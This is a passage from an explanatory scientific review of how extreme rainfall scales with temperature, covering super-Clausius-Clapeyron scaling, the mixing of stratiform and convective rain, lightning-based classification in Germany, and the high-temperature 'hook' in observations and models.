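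The remaining cause is atmospheric circulation, which determines how strongly air rises in a storm and where storms go. Pfahl, O'Gorman and Fischer (2017), in *Understanding the regional pattern of projected future changes in extreme precipitation*, separated its effect from that of moisture in 22 global climate models. At every grid point, they found the wettest day of each year from 1950 to 2100 and recorded the temperature and updraught at each height on that day. They put these into O'Gorman's equation for heavy rain, leaving out the precipitation efficiency, which matters more for short, local storms. The calculated pattern of change matched the pattern in the models' rain with a correlation of 0.96 across the map.

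They then repeated the calculation with each place's updraught fixed at its average for the whole 150 years. This left the thermodynamic contribution, or moisture effect, which was positive everywhere and mostly between 4 and 8 percent per degree of global warming. Subtracting it from the full result gave the dynamical contribution, which varied greatly from place to place. It strengthened extremes in the Asian monsoon region and the central Pacific, and weakened them around the Mediterranean and in Central America, southern Africa and Australia.

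Over parts of the subtropical oceans, ascent weakened enough to make the heaviest rain lighter despite the extra vapour. Pfahl and colleagues attribute about half of this to a poleward shift of the subtropical dry zones. The Hadley circulation carries air up near the equator and brings it down over these zones, and it is widening. Across 82 percent of the land area, at least 80 percent of the models showed an increase in extremes. Across the rest, the models disagreed too much to establish whether extremes would increase or decrease.

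Most of the disagreement came from the updraughts, as in the older global models that Muller and colleagues discuss. Monsoon depressions, for example, may be too small for the models' coarse grids to resolve. A more accurate CC rate would therefore do almost nothing to narrow a regional forecast.

The models' pattern fits some of the observed regional rates, including the weak rise around the Mediterranean and the fall in southern Australia. The fit is only suggestive, because averaging over many models removes natural climate swings that remain in any real record. For southern Australia, Sun and colleagues cite research linking the decline to the widening Hadley circulation, fewer rain-bearing weather systems, and wind changes that followed Antarctic ozone loss. Most of their Australian gauges are in the south, and they mention other studies that found increases in the north-west and for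 the continent as a whole.

A temperature coefficient fitted at one gauge combines the effects of moisture and circulation, as Marra and colleagues pointed out. A fitted rate of 2 percent per degree could result from a 6 percent gain from moisture and a 4 percent loss from weaker ascent. These proportions may change. If ozone loss or air pollution caused some of the past change in circulation, that part will not continue to grow with temperature, but extrapolating the 2 percent rate would assume that it does.

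The uneven distribution of gauges could also bias the global average. Most are in the northern middle latitudes, and few are in the regions where models project declines. Sun and colleagues compared their network with a map of model projections and concluded that it samples places with fairly typical rates for land. This supports the land average, provided the models are right about places with few measurements. Land gauges cannot confirm the projected declines over the subtropical oceans.

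### Short downpours in Germany

Westra and colleagues warn that their rate applies to daily totals and may not hold for shorter periods. One reason to suspect a difference is that day-to-day scaling rates for short downpours often exceed the CC rate. Checking this against long-term trends requires decades of rainfall measured at least hourly.

*Do short-duration precipitation extremes follow observed temperature trends* (Haerter, Hollstein and Da Silva, 2026) compares trends in temperature and short-duration rainfall extremes in Germany over the past 30 years. Temperatures rose markedly, but the extremes increased only modestly or not detectably. The paper is a conference abstract and gives no numerical trends or error ranges, so it is weak evidence on its own. Thirty years is also a short period. If Germany warmed by 1 °C in that time, the CC rate would imply an increase of only 7 percent,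 which random variation could easily hide.

Haerter and colleagues also report in the abstract that the temperature during dry intervals before rain rose far less than the overall average temperature, while relative humidity stayed almost constant. They infer that rain in Germany tends to begin at moderate temperatures, so the additional hot days raise the average without bringing heavier storms.

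If the annual average temperature rises by 1.5 °C but the air before rain warms by only 0.5 °C, rain that follows the CC rate exactly will increase by 3.4 percent, or about 2.3 percent per degree of average warming. The simulations by Pfahl and colleagues show a similar effect in daily rain. In some regions, the air's capacity for vapour grew less on the wettest days than it did on average over the year, because those days moved towards the colder part of the year. An analyst who used annual temperature as the covariate there would find a small coefficient and might wrongly conclude that the CC relation had failed.

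## Why do short downpours appear to rise faster than seven percent per degree?

When rainy days are compared, the heaviest rain over an hour or less is often 10 to 14 percent more intense for each additional degree of temperature. Hydrologists call any increase clearly faster than the Clausius–Clapeyron (CC) rate "super-CC scaling". They disagree about its cause. Thunderstorms may strengthen with temperature by more than the extra vapour explains, or warmer days may have more thunderstorms. The most detailed observations, from Germany, support the second explanation, but fine-scale climate simulations still produce increases above the CC rate for the rarest hourly extremes.

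### Fourteen percent at De Bilt

De Bilt, the seat of the Dutch weather service KNMI, has an hourly rainfall record that starts in 1906. In 2008 Geert Lenderink and Erik van Meijgaard of KNMI binned its wet hours to estimate a day-to-day scaling rate. They used the day's average temperature because the temperature of a single hour depends heavily on sunshine, and they wanted a figure for the whole air mass.

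According to KNMI's *Linking changes in hourly precipitation extremes to the Clausius-Clapeyron relation*, the high percentiles of hourly rain rose by about 7 percent per degree on cool days and by about 14 percent per degree on days warmer than about 10 °C. The most extreme hourly rain in records from Belgium and Switzerland rose in much the same way, while daily totals rose at about the CC rate or more slowly. KNMI later found a rise of 14 percent per degree of dew point in Hong Kong and at about 30 Dutch stations.

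Lenderink and van Meijgaard suggested that the same relation could predict hourly extremes in a warmer climate. In a regional climate model, these extremes increased by 10 to 20 percent per degree over large parts of central Europe. However, the model's grid cells were 25 km wide, which is too coarse to simulate individual thunderstorms.

### A change in the kind of rain

Haerter and Berg (2009), in *Unexpected rise in extreme precipitation caused by a shift in rain type?*, proposed a statistical explanation. Stratiform rain falls steadily from broad layers of cloud, often along a front, and typically lasts four to six hours in the Netherlands. Convective rain comes from thunderstorm-type updraughts, is much heavier and typically lasts about an hour. Most rain on cool days is stratiform, and the convective share is larger on warmer days. A percentile of all the rain therefore rises with temperature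 partly because the mixture changes, even if each type follows the CC rate exactly.

The size of this effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose that the intensities of each type follow an exponential distribution, in which heavier rain becomes steadily rarer, and that the convective mean is eight times the stratiform mean. If c is the convective share of wet intervals and m_c and m_s are the two means, the proportion of wet intervals with an intensity above x is

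c exp(−x/m_c) + (1 − c) exp(−x/m_s)

The 99th percentile is the value of x that is exceeded with probability 0.01. In this example, both means rise by 7 percent per degree over 5 °C, while the convective share rises from 5 to 10 percent.

| | Cooler days | Days 5 °C warmer | Rise per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean stratiform intensity | 1.0 mm/h | 1.4 mm/h | 7% |
| Mean convective intensity | 8.0 mm/h | 11.2 mm/h | 7% |
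| 99th percentile, stratiform only | 4.6 mm/h | 6.5 mm/h | 7% |
| 99th percentile, convective only | 36.8 mm/h | 51.7 mm/h | 7% |
| 99th percentile, all rain | 12.9 mm/h | 25.8 mm/h | 14.9% |

The 99th percentile of all rain doubles, although neither type of rain intensifies faster than the CC rate. Of every 1,000 wet intervals, ten lie above that percentile, and practically all ten are convective. The number of convective intervals per 1,000 rises from 50 on the cooler days to 100 on the warmer days, so those ten go from being the top fifth of convective intervals to the top tenth. This shift alone would raise the percentile by 43 percent, or 7.4 percent per degree, even if neither type of rain became heavier.

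The extra increase depends on the initial share. If the share doubled from 2 to 4 percent over the same 5 °C, the pooled rate would be 18.6 percent per degree. If it doubled from 20 to 40 percent, the rate would be 11.5 percent per degree. A measured rate of about twice the CC rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a physical law with that value.

The mixture of stratiform and convective rain would also explain the break in the De Bilt curve. While convective rain makes up much less than 1 percent of wet hours, the 99th percentile is essentially a stratiform value and rises at the CC rate. It starts to rise faster once the convective share exceeds about 1 percent. The 99.9th percentile does so at a share of about 0.1 percent, which is reached on cooler days. KNMI did find that the steeper rise began at slightly lower temperatures for the most extreme hours.

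### Could thunderstorms themselves intensify faster?

Lenderink and van Meijgaard (2009) published a response under the same title. According to KNMI's account, mixing could influence the result, but most of it comes from the physics of thunderstorms. The account reports almost the same rate at high temperatures when only summer rain is included, and a super-CC rate for hours that weather observers had labelled convective. Neither test removes the mixture completely, because some summer rain is stratiform and a thunderstorm often has a wide area of steady rain around it, which an observer might record under the same label.

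The physical explanation is that condensation releases heat, which can strengthen an updraught. Warmer air supplies more vapour to condense, and a stronger updraught carries up still more, releasing more heat. In the simplified storm described earlier, if the vapour near the ground and the mass of rising air each increased by 7 percent, rainfall would increase by 14.5 percent.

It is doubtful that updraughts gain that much. Molnar, Fatichi and colleagues (2015), in *Storm type effects on super Clausius-Clapeyron scaling of intense rainstorm properties*, cite a calculation by Loriaux and colleagues for a single steady plume of rising air. The plume's rainfall increased by about 10 percent per degree, with 7 percent from moisture and 3 percent from faster ascent. In the simulations by Abbott and colleagues, changes in the updraughts added at most about 2 percent. Those simulations ran until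 the air at every height had adjusted to the warmer sea. On a single hot day, the air near the ground may be warm and moist while the air several kilometres up is no warmer than usual, and this contrast favours strong updraughts. So even if updraughts are stronger on hot days than on cool ones, they might not strengthen as much in a warmer climate.

A storm may also draw in moisture from a wider area. An updraught that lifts more air must draw in more from the sides, some of it along the ground from well outside the cloud. Berg, Moseley and Haerter (2013), in *Strong increase in convective precipitation in response to higher temperatures*, suggest that convective plumes take in more moist air from their surroundings as the temperature rises. The CC rate limits the vapour in each kilogram of saturated air but not how much air a storm collects. Rain at one gauge could then increase by much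 more than 7 percent per degree, at the expense of rain that would have fallen nearby or on a later day.

Another proposed cause is the cold pool, a layer of chilled air that forms when some falling rain evaporates. This air is dense, so it sinks and spreads along the ground. Its edge lifts the warm, moist air in its path, which can set off new thunderstorms beside the old one. If heavier rain produces stronger cold pools, storms might organise into larger or longer-lasting groups as the temperature rises.

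In *Super-Clausius-Clapeyron scaling of rainfall in a model squall line* (2013), Singleton and Toumi simulated a squall line, a long row of thunderstorms that a cold pool helps to sustain, at different temperatures. Its heaviest rain over periods of up to an hour increased at the CC rate below 24 °C and at up to twice that rate above 24 °C. Over longer periods, the relation broke down at high temperatures because the line moved faster. The storm's average rainfall increased at about 1.5 times the CC rate across the whole temperature range.

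All of these mechanisms would make convective rain exceed the CC rate even when analysed on its own, whereas the rain-type explanation requires only a change in the mix of convective and stratiform rain. Researchers can therefore test the two explanations by analysing each type of rain separately, provided they can tell the types apart.

### Separating the two types

Berg and colleagues separated convective from stratiform rain in records from 90 gauges in south-western Germany, taken every five minutes for about eight years. To do this, they used the cloud types that observers at weather stations had noted every three hours. They took cumulus and cumulonimbus, the clouds of showers and thunderstorms, as a sign of convective rain, and the layer clouds stratus and nimbostratus as a sign of stratiform rain. They divided Germany into quadrants and labelled a whole quadrant convective or stratiform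 if its stations reported only that type of cloud.

Stratiform extremes did not rise faster than the CC rate by a statistically significant amount, but convective extremes rose substantially faster above about 10 °C. Relative humidity near the ground stayed almost constant with temperature in stratiform conditions but fell in convective conditions, so vapour near the ground increased more slowly than the CC rate while convective rain intensified faster. Berg and colleagues took this as a sign that the air motions in thunderstorms respond strongly to temperature. Peter Berg and Jan Haerter had proposed the statistical explanation four years earlier, and this study, which they co-wrote, provided the best evidence that it was incomplete.

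Molnar and colleagues used lightning to identify convective rain in 10-minute data from 59 Swiss stations. They analysed whole rain events between April and September, counting rain as a new event after two dry hours. They classed an event as convective if sensors had detected lightning within about 30 km. The table shows the change per degree of air temperature in the intensity that 5 percent of events exceeded, averaged across stations.

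| | Events without lightning | Events with lightning | All events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average intensity of the event | 6.5% | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| Heaviest 10 minutes of the event | 6.9% | 9.3% | 13.0% |

The pooled rate is higher than the rate for either group, as the rain-type explanation predicts. At Wynau, a station on the Swiss Plateau, both groups had a rate of 6 percent per degree, but the rate for all events was 10 to 11 percent. Mixing does not explain everything in the table, since the rate for events with lightning was still 2 or 3 percentage points above the CC rate. Molnar and colleagues note that this agrees with the plume calculation. Rates twice the CC rate were rare even in convective rain.

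Some of the variation between places comes from using air temperature, which is a poor guide to moisture when the air is dry. *Consistent large-scale response of hourly extreme precipitation to temperature variation* (2021) reports rates based on dew point for more than 7,000 hourly gauges worldwide. Over 60 percent of the gauges had rates between one and two times the CC rate, with the highest median, about 1.5 times the CC rate, in the tropics. Rates for whole regions were close to the CC rate but higher in Europe, and hourly extremes consistently had higher rates than daily ones. Super-CC scaling is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to a few European records, but these results do not identify its cause, because both explanations allow for such rates.

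### Lightning within five kilometres

A single label for a quadrant of Germany, or for everything within 30 km of a gauge, can cover stratiform and convective rain at once. Da Silva and Haerter (2025), in *Super-Clausius–Clapeyron scaling of extreme precipitation explained by shift from stratiform to convective*, separated the two types on a much finer scale. They used 514 German stations that recorded rain and dew point every 10 minutes from 2005 to 2020, and a European network that detects more than 90 percent of cloud-to-ground lightning and locates it to within about 500 metres.

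They classified the rain in a 10-minute interval as convective only if lightning struck within 5 km of the gauge during that interval, and as stratiform only if there was no lightning within 300 km during a three-hour window. About half of the rain events met neither definition and stayed unclassified.

For each interval they took the highest dew point of the previous three hours, using only readings made while it was dry. This was meant to measure the air flowing into the storm rather than the air flowing out, which evaporating rain changes. They then sorted the intervals into ten dew point classes of equal size and found the 99th percentile of rainfall in each.

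Convective and stratiform extremes each rose at about the CC rate, but at the same dew point the convective extremes were about eight times as heavy. Stratiform rain was most frequent near a dew point of 5 °C and convective rain near 18 °C. Between 7 and 22 °C, the convective share of all rain intervals grew by about 41 percent per degree. Extremes of all rain together, however, rose at nearly twice the CC rate.

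Da Silva and Haerter then relaxed the definition of convective rain step by step, while keeping the same gauges and years. When they counted rain as convective only if lightning occurred within 5 km, convective extremes rose at about 0.9 times the CC rate. The slope increased gradually with the radius, reaching about 1.5 times the CC rate at 300 km. Beyond 20 km, it was no longer statistically compatible with the CC rate. The stratiform slope also changed with the radius, falling from about 1.5 times the CC rate when they excluded only rain with lightning within 5 km to about the CC rate when they excluded rain with lightning within 300 km.

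They also imitated the definitions used by Berg and colleagues and by Molnar and colleagues, and found super-CC rates for convective rain in their own data. This is the most persuasive part of the study because it explains why careful earlier work reached a different conclusion. The CC rate for convective extremes also held when they changed the percentile, the minimum amount that counted as rain and the width of the dew point classes. With hourly totals, they found the CC rate only when they used lightning detected less than 10 km away.

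The extremes of the unclassified half also rose at nearly the CC rate, at intensities between those of the other two groups. Da Silva and Haerter generated artificial rain to check whether mixing could produce this pattern. They gave the two types exponentially distributed intensities that differed eightfold in size and grew at the CC rate, and they increased the convective share by 41 percent per degree. The artificial curves closely resembled the real ones, so mixing is enough to explain the German data. However, the team had chosen one setting, how quickly the chance of convective rain falls with distance from lightning, to match the unclassified rain.

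Lightning is an imperfect test for convective rain because it needs a vigorous updraught, and many showers never produce lightning. If warmth strengthened ordinary showers until some of them produced lightning, the analysis would move those showers into the convective class and count a physical strengthening as a change in the mixture of rain types. Even then, rain close to lightning might still follow the CC rate. Da Silva and Haerter acknowledge that their stratiform class probably still contains some convective rain without lightning, and suggest that this is why stratiform extremes rise slightly faster than the CC rate. Their evidence counts strongly against an unusual intensification within established thunderstorm cells, but it is weaker on why there are more such cells on warm days.

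### Whole storms

Flooding depends on the combined rain of both types from a whole storm. This total can increase with temperature faster than the CC rate even when neither type does on its own.

The clearest case is the mesoscale convective system, a group of thunderstorms that merges into a rain area 100 km or more across. These systems contain intense convective cells surrounded by broad areas of lighter rain. Da Silva and Haerter tracked them by radar and found that each type of rain still followed roughly the CC rate. But the convective share grew by about 25 percent per degree, so extremes of the two types combined rose faster than the CC rate.

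Da Silva and Haerter also compared storms by duration, using the intensity–duration–frequency curves that engineers use to size drains. These curves give the average intensity that storms of a given length reach once in a stated number of years. They drew one curve for storms that followed dew points of 10 to 15 °C and another for dew points of 15 to 20 °C. For storms of 15 to 60 minutes, the intensity with a five-year return period rose faster than the CC rate from the first curve to the second. The increase in the convective share had the greatest effect at these durations, which are also the ones that cause flash floods in towns. For storms longer than an hour, the intensity rose at the CC rate or more slowly.

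In a later conference abstract, *More intense and more dispersed convective cell clusters in European MCSs*, Da Silva and Haerter (2026) examined how the German systems change with temperature. As temperature rose, the convective clusters within the systems became larger and more numerous but also more spread out. The systems' total area, their speed and the persistence of their convective rain did not change systematically.

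In a statistical model, the CC-rate increase at each point accounted for about 80 percent of the increase in rainfall averaged over areas 10 to 100 km across. Larger clusters and more numerous clusters each added about 20 percent, and the wider spacing between clusters subtracted about 20 percent. If rain at each point increases by 7 percent per degree, these proportions imply an increase of nearly 9 percent per degree for the area. The excess over the CC rate is much smaller for an area's average rainfall than for the extremes of all rain at a single gauge. The abstract offers little support for the idea that storms cluster more tightly as it gets warmer, although it reports no direct test of cold pools.

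### From warm days to a warmer climate

The two explanations imply different forecasts. According to KNMI's account, global warming will probably not greatly change the ratio of convective to large-scale rain events. If mixing of these two types causes the super-CC rate, hourly extremes should then increase by about 7 percent per degree of warming. If thunderstorm physics causes it, they could increase by up to 14 percent per degree.

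The assumption about the ratio could be wrong. Molnar and colleagues estimate that convective events became more frequent in Switzerland over about 30 years, with statistically significant changes at 30 percent of stations. They had lightning data for only part of that time, so they counted an event as convective if its heaviest 10 minutes exceeded a fixed threshold. A general increase in intensity would also raise that count, so the trend does not establish that the ratio changed. The 30-year trends in short German downpours, described earlier, do not establish whether it changed either.

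Simulations fine enough to represent thunderstorms directly are the best evidence for super-CC rates in a future climate. In *Scaling and responses of extreme hourly precipitation in three climate experiments*, Lenderink, de Vries and colleagues (2021) used a model of western Europe with 2.5 km grid cells. They first repeated ten wet summer months with the incoming air 2 °C warmer at every height and its relative humidity unchanged. Moderate to high hourly extremes increased by about 11 percent per degree. The large-scale weather was almost the same in both runs, so a shift from frontal days to thunderstorm days cannot explain the increase, although the convective share of the rain could still have grown within the same weather patterns.

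Lenderink and colleagues also ran two more realistic experiments, each covering 11 years. One added the monthly changes in temperature, humidity and winds that a global model projects for 1.5 °C of global warming. The other took its end-of-century weather directly from the global model. Moderate extremes now increased at the CC rate or more slowly, mainly because it rained less often. The most extreme hours still increased by about 10 to 14 percent per degree.

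Mixing alone can't easily explain the high rate for the rarest hours. In the worked example, the pooled rate falls from 14.9 percent at the 99th percentile to 10.5 percent at the 99.9th and 9.3 percent at the 99.99th, because doubling the number of thunderstorms raises a threshold less when only exceptional thunderstorms exceed it. These figures assume an exponential distribution and would differ for another shape, but they suggest that something besides a change of rain type contributes to the high rate in the simulations. Eleven years contain few such extreme hours at any one place, so Lenderink and colleagues had to pool large areas to estimate the rates. The simulations predate the German lightning study and do not repeat its test.

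### Heavier rain on fewer days

The decrease in rainy hours in these simulations points to another way for intensity to exceed the CC rate. Yin, Gao and Porporato (2026), in *Scaling of Rainfall Intensity and Frequency with Rising Temperatures*, a preprint, write average rainfall as

P = λh

where λ is the fraction of days that are wet and h is the average rainfall on a wet day. For small changes, the percentage changes in λ and h add up to the percentage change in P. If average rainfall increases by 2 percent per degree and wet-day rainfall by 7 percent, wet days must become about 5 percent less frequent.

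Yin and colleagues extended this to extremes with records from nearly 50,000 gauges. They divided each wet day's rainfall by the wet-day average for that gauge and 15-year period. The resulting distributions had almost the same shape in different regions and periods. A high percentile of wet-day rainfall is therefore roughly a fixed multiple of the wet-day average, so both change by about the same percentage. In East Asia, for example, average rainfall over all days showed almost no trend, but rainfall on wet days increased at the CC rate or faster as wet days became rarer.

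The most common combination of changes across gauges included wet-day rainfall increasing at the CC rate per degree of global warming, though most individual gauges had lower rates. Where rain became heavier, it also tended to become less frequent. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the water balance. A very heavy storm removes much of the moisture from the air, and more of its rain runs off the land instead of soaking in, which leaves less water to evaporate. The air then takes longer to regain enough moisture for the next storm. A local increase above the CC rate would not need more vapour in total if it came with longer dry spells.

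The evidence for this trade-off is incomplete. The trade-off disappears in ERA5, a global reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model, and only partly reappears when the comparison is limited to gauge locations. The analysis also covers daily totals, not hourly extremes, where super-CC rates are most common. A thunderstorm and a weak front can produce the same daily total, so a constant distribution of daily rainfall does not rule out a change in the mixture of rain types.

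Changes in how often it rains can also make rain seem more intense, because most scaling studies calculate percentiles from wet hours only. Suppose a gauge records 1,000 wet hours with exponentially distributed intensities and a mean of 2 mm. The 99th percentile is 9.2 mm, and ten hours exceed it. If warming eliminated the 500 lightest hours and left the rest unchanged, the top 1 percent would contain only five hours. The 99th percentile would rise by 15 percent, to 10.6 mm, although no hour had become wetter.

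## Where and why does the relation between temperature and heavy rain break?

Heavy rain often becomes heavier as the air warms, but only up to a certain temperature, usually somewhere between 15 and 26 °C. On the hottest days it becomes lighter. Hydrologists call this curve the hook. The Clausius–Clapeyron (CC) relation still holds on those days, since air at 35 °C can contain more vapour than air at 25 °C. Rain may decline because hot air lacks moisture or because storms end sooner. The decline may also come from the data, if the records contain too few hot wet days or the storm had cooled the air at the thermometer. An engineer in a hot town needs to know which explanation applies, because the hook seems to imply that downpours will become lighter as the climate warms.

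### The peak and the fall

Hardwick Jones, Westra and Sharma (2010), in *Observed relationships between extreme sub-daily precipitation, surface temperature, and relative humidity*, analysed 137 Australian gauges that recorded rain every six minutes. They paired the heaviest hour of each wet day with that day's average temperature, then sorted each gauge's days by temperature into 12 groups of equal size. The hourly rainfall exceeded on 1 percent of these days rose with temperature at about the CC rate, and possibly faster in some regions, up to a temperature between 20 and 26 °C, and fell above it. In the tropical north, extremes decreased with temperature overall, by more than 13 percent per degree at several stations.

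The relation also has a hook in southern France. *Scaling of precipitation extremes with temperature in the French Mediterranean region* (Drobinski, Alonzo and colleagues, 2016) used three-hourly readings from 220 stations. Rainfall extremes rose at close to the CC rate up to about 15 °C, then rose more slowly or, at most stations, fell. Hardwick Jones and colleagues also cite a 2009 study of daily rain in Europe by Peter Berg and others.

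| Region | Rain measured | Temperature at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Australia | Heaviest hour of a wet day | About 20 °C |
| Northern Australia, outside the far north | Heaviest hour of a wet day | Up to 26 °C |
| Europe | Daily total | 15 to 20 °C |
| Southern France | Three-hour total | About 15 °C |

Utsumi, Seto and colleagues (2011), in *Does higher surface temperature intensify extreme precipitation?*, compared daily precipitation extremes with temperature around the world. As temperature increased, extremes rose across the whole range at high latitudes and fell across the whole range in the tropics. They rose and then fell only in the middle latitudes. This is roughly what one would expect if cold places had only the rising part of the curve and the tropics only the falling part.

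However, the temperature at which the peak occurs varies with region and season. In Australia, it was higher nearer the equator, and on average 3.9 °C higher in summer and autumn than in winter and spring. A limit set by the physics of water would not change with the season, so the cause of the peak must vary with region and time of year. That cause could therefore also change as the climate warms.

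### Too little moisture on hot days

Suppose saturated air leaves a sea surface at 22 °C and moves inland. If the land warms it to 30 °C without adding vapour, its relative humidity drops to 62 percent, and at 35 °C to 47 percent. The warmer air can contain more vapour, but it has no more than when it left the coast. In this example, the temperature of the air no longer indicates how much water a storm can use once it exceeds 22 °C.

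Hardwick Jones and colleagues found evidence for this in Australian humidity records. On cooler wet days, relative humidity sometimes came close to 100 percent. From somewhere between 20 and 26 °C, even the highest humidity values began to fall, and rainfall extremes began to fall at the same temperatures. Both declines started at higher temperatures at lower latitudes and in the warmer half of the year, as expected if sea temperature determines where they start.

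This is good evidence that a moisture shortage contributes to the Australian hook, but it does not isolate its effect, because hot days also tend to have different weather systems from cool ones. Hardwick Jones and colleagues warn against inferring cause and effect from the curve.

### Shorter storms

A storm's total rainfall is its average intensity multiplied by its duration. If intensity rises by 7 percent per degree and duration falls by 10 percent per degree, the total falls by about 4 percent per degree. Daily totals would then decline with temperature even though the rain fell harder.

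Utsumi and colleagues attribute the decline in the middle latitudes largely to this effect. They also examined sub-hourly records from Japan, as Drobinski and colleagues describe. Extremes over 10 minutes did not fall at high temperatures, even where daily extremes did. As the measuring period shrank from a day to 10 minutes, the scaling rate approached the CC rate. *Are dependencies of extreme rainfall on humidity more reliable in convection-permitting climate models?* (Lenderink, Ban and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from Visser and colleagues (2021), who analysed whole rain events instead of fixed hours. The events became shorter at high temperatures, which produced the hook, but their peak intensity kept rising.

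Shorter storms cannot fully explain the curve that Hardwick Jones and colleagues found, because the peak appeared at every duration they analysed, down to six minutes. Where shorter storms are the main cause, though, the hook is falsely reassuring for anyone designing a city drain. The drain can overflow within half an hour, and rain intensity over that time may still increase with temperature when the daily total does not.

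### Too few hot wet days

Boessenkool, Bürger and Heistermann (2016), in *Effects of sample size on estimation of rainfall extremes at high temperatures*, propose a purely statistical explanation for the break. Very hot days with rain are rare in 60 years of German summer data, so gauges may not yet have recorded the most intense rain possible at those temperatures.

The estimated curve can bend down at high temperatures while the true one keeps rising at the Clausius–Clapeyron (CC) rate, because an empirical percentile cannot exceed the largest value in the sample. Suppose that hourly amounts in a hot temperature class follow an exponential distribution with mean m. The true 99.9th percentile is then 6.9m. If the class contains only 50 wet hours, the largest of them will average about 4.5m, which is 35 percent too low. At the CC rate of 7 percent per degree, it would take more than six degrees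 of warming to make up that difference.

The bias is much smaller for less extreme percentiles. In the same class of 50 hours, the true 99th percentile is 4.6m, close to the average largest value. Analysts can also guard against the bias by putting the same number of days in each class, as Hardwick Jones and colleagues did at each gauge (typically 233 days). Sample size would therefore not have lowered the hot end of their curves more than the cool end. Undersampling is a plausible cause of the hook in studies that use temperature classes of equal width, especially for the rarest extremes, but a poor explanation for the hook in their Australian data.

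### Storms that lower the temperature

Rain and cloud affect temperature, but all scaling rates treat temperature as the cause and rain as the effect. Thick cloud blocks sunlight, falling rain chills the air as it evaporates, and downdraughts bring colder air to the ground. A day's average temperature can therefore be low because it rained heavily.

Suppose two storms form in air at 28 °C. One drops 60 mm of rain and lowers the day's average temperature to 24 °C, while the other drops 20 mm and lowers it to 27 °C. On a plot of rain against daily temperature, rain appears to decrease by 31 percent per degree, although the air was equally warm before both storms. In the tropics, where temperature otherwise varies little from day to day, even modest cooling by rain could largely determine the slope.

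Visser and colleagues (2020) list local cooling and moisture limits among the published explanations for negative slopes. In European measurements, heavy rain and cooling do occur together. Lenderink and colleagues found a scaling rate of about twice the CC rate for rain during which the temperature dropped by more than 2 °C, and much lower rates where it had risen. They note that a passing cold front could produce the same association, since it brings both heavy rain and colder air.

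Using a temperature from before the storm avoids some of this error, but it may not remove all of it, because cloudy, unsettled weather can keep the air cool for days before the heaviest rain. Hardwick Jones and colleagues found that the slope in northern Australia stayed negative whether they used the daily average, the daily maximum or the temperature at a single time. The daily maximum often comes before an afternoon storm, so air chilled by the storm is unlikely to be the whole cause there.

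### What dew point corrects

Dew point measures the vapour in the air directly, so using it in place of air temperature should remove the part of the hook that comes from hot, dry air. Southern France allows a rough check, because Drobinski and colleagues found the hook there using air temperature. Lenderink and colleagues used dew point for hourly rain between May and September, at 34 inland stations in southern France and 33 in the Netherlands. They took the dew point four hours before the rain, mainly so that the storm would not affect it. In both regions, the highest percentiles of hourly rain rose at a nearly constant rate of about 13 percent per degree between dew points of 10 and 20 °C.

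The two French studies also used different stations, seasons and rainfall durations, so the change of covariate may not explain the whole difference. Much of the steady 13 percent increase could come from the change from stratiform to convective rain, so it doesn't establish that individual storms intensify that fast.

At 25 stations near the Mediterranean coast, the rate varied with both dew point and season. Lenderink and colleagues suggest that the moisture for storms there may arrive higher in the atmosphere, or that the wind pattern controls the storms more than local humidity does. Dew point is normally measured two metres above the ground, so it can be a poor guide to the air that a storm draws in.

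The height of the measurement matters for air temperature too. *Overview of Observed Clausius-Clapeyron Scaling of Extreme Precipitation in Midlatitudes* (2020) lists results for hourly rain in Vienna. The scaling rate with temperature near the ground was below 7 percent per degree up to 12 °C and about 14 percent per degree above that. The 99th percentile rose by 7 percent per degree over the whole range when plotted against temperature several kilometres up, in the cloud layer. The break therefore appeared only with near-ground temperature, though one city is little evidence.

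An engineer who uses a dew point rate also needs a forecast of dew point. If air over land warms from 25 to 28 °C and its relative humidity falls from 60 to 57 percent, its dew point rises by only 2 °C. Multiplying that rate by the 3 °C of air warming is the same kind of mistake as multiplying a global rate by regional warming.

### Drier air with the same dew point

Air with a dew point of 15 °C has a relative humidity of 73 percent at 20 °C and 40 percent at 30 °C. A model with dew point as its only covariate gives the same rainfall for both. Simulations and observations both show that the rainfall differs, but they give opposite results for which air produces the heavier rain.

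Simulations by van der Drift and O'Gorman, in which a drier surface lowered relative humidity, suggest that rain is lighter in drier air. From the wettest run to the driest, vapour near the ground fell by 22 percent, but the heaviest rain rates fell by 44 percent. A dew point model with the CC rate would therefore have predicted only about half of the decline in rain rates.

Evaporation of falling rain, one of the three effects described earlier, caused nearly three quarters of the decline. The cloud base rose from about 640 to 1,720 metres, so rain fell through a deeper and drier layer, and the share of condensed water that reached the ground dropped from about 30 to 20 percent.

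Weaker updraughts caused about a fifth. Rising air becomes buoyant only above the cloud base, so the higher cloud base slowed its ascent between about 2 and 4 km, where it still had plenty of vapour to condense. The direct loss of condensation below the new cloud base contributed only about a twentieth, because updraughts are weak so near the ground.

Rain was also more sensitive to humidity in drier air. It decreased by 1.4 percent for each percentage-point drop in relative humidity between the two wettest simulations and by 2.5 percent between the two driest.

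Lenderink and colleagues found the opposite in their observations. They grouped hours by dew point depression, the gap between air temperature and dew point, which is larger when relative humidity is lower. At a dew point of 15 °C, the 99th percentile of hourly rain was about 10 mm when the gap was less than 3 °C and 15 to 17 mm when it was more than 6 °C.

Much of that difference comes from counting only hours with rain, which makes rain look more intense where light showers are rarer. It rained in roughly 10 to 15 percent of hours when the air was humid, but in 1 to 4 percent of hours when it was dry.

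Suppose, for example, that rain falls in 12 percent of humid hours and 2.5 percent of dry hours, that the amounts follow an exponential distribution, and that the average wet hour is 60 percent heavier in dry conditions. The 99th percentile of wet hours is then also 60 percent higher in dry conditions, but the amount exceeded once in every 1,000 hours, counting hours without rain, is only 8 percent higher. When Lenderink and colleagues included hours without rain in their real data, the difference shrank to between 10 and 20 percent.

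They regard this as a lower bound because dry air often accompanies high-pressure systems, which suppress storms for other reasons. Including hours without rain may therefore hide some of the strengthening effect of low humidity. They suggest drier air could strengthen storms in several ways. At a given dew point, drier air is also hotter, and strong heating from the ground can feed updraughts. Air near the ground may also have to build up more energy before it can break through a stable layer above, and evaporating rain may produce stronger cold pools that set off new storms.

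The two results can both be right because they concern different changes. Van der Drift and O'Gorman made the average air drier and let the simulated atmosphere settle into a new balance. Their simulations left out the daily cycle of heating and large-scale weather, both of which affect European summer storms. Lenderink and colleagues compared drier and more humid hours within one climate, where a dry hour may also be an unusually unstable one. Until someone reconciles the two results, the sign of the humidity effect in a particular region is uncertain.

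### Humidity in two kinds of climate model

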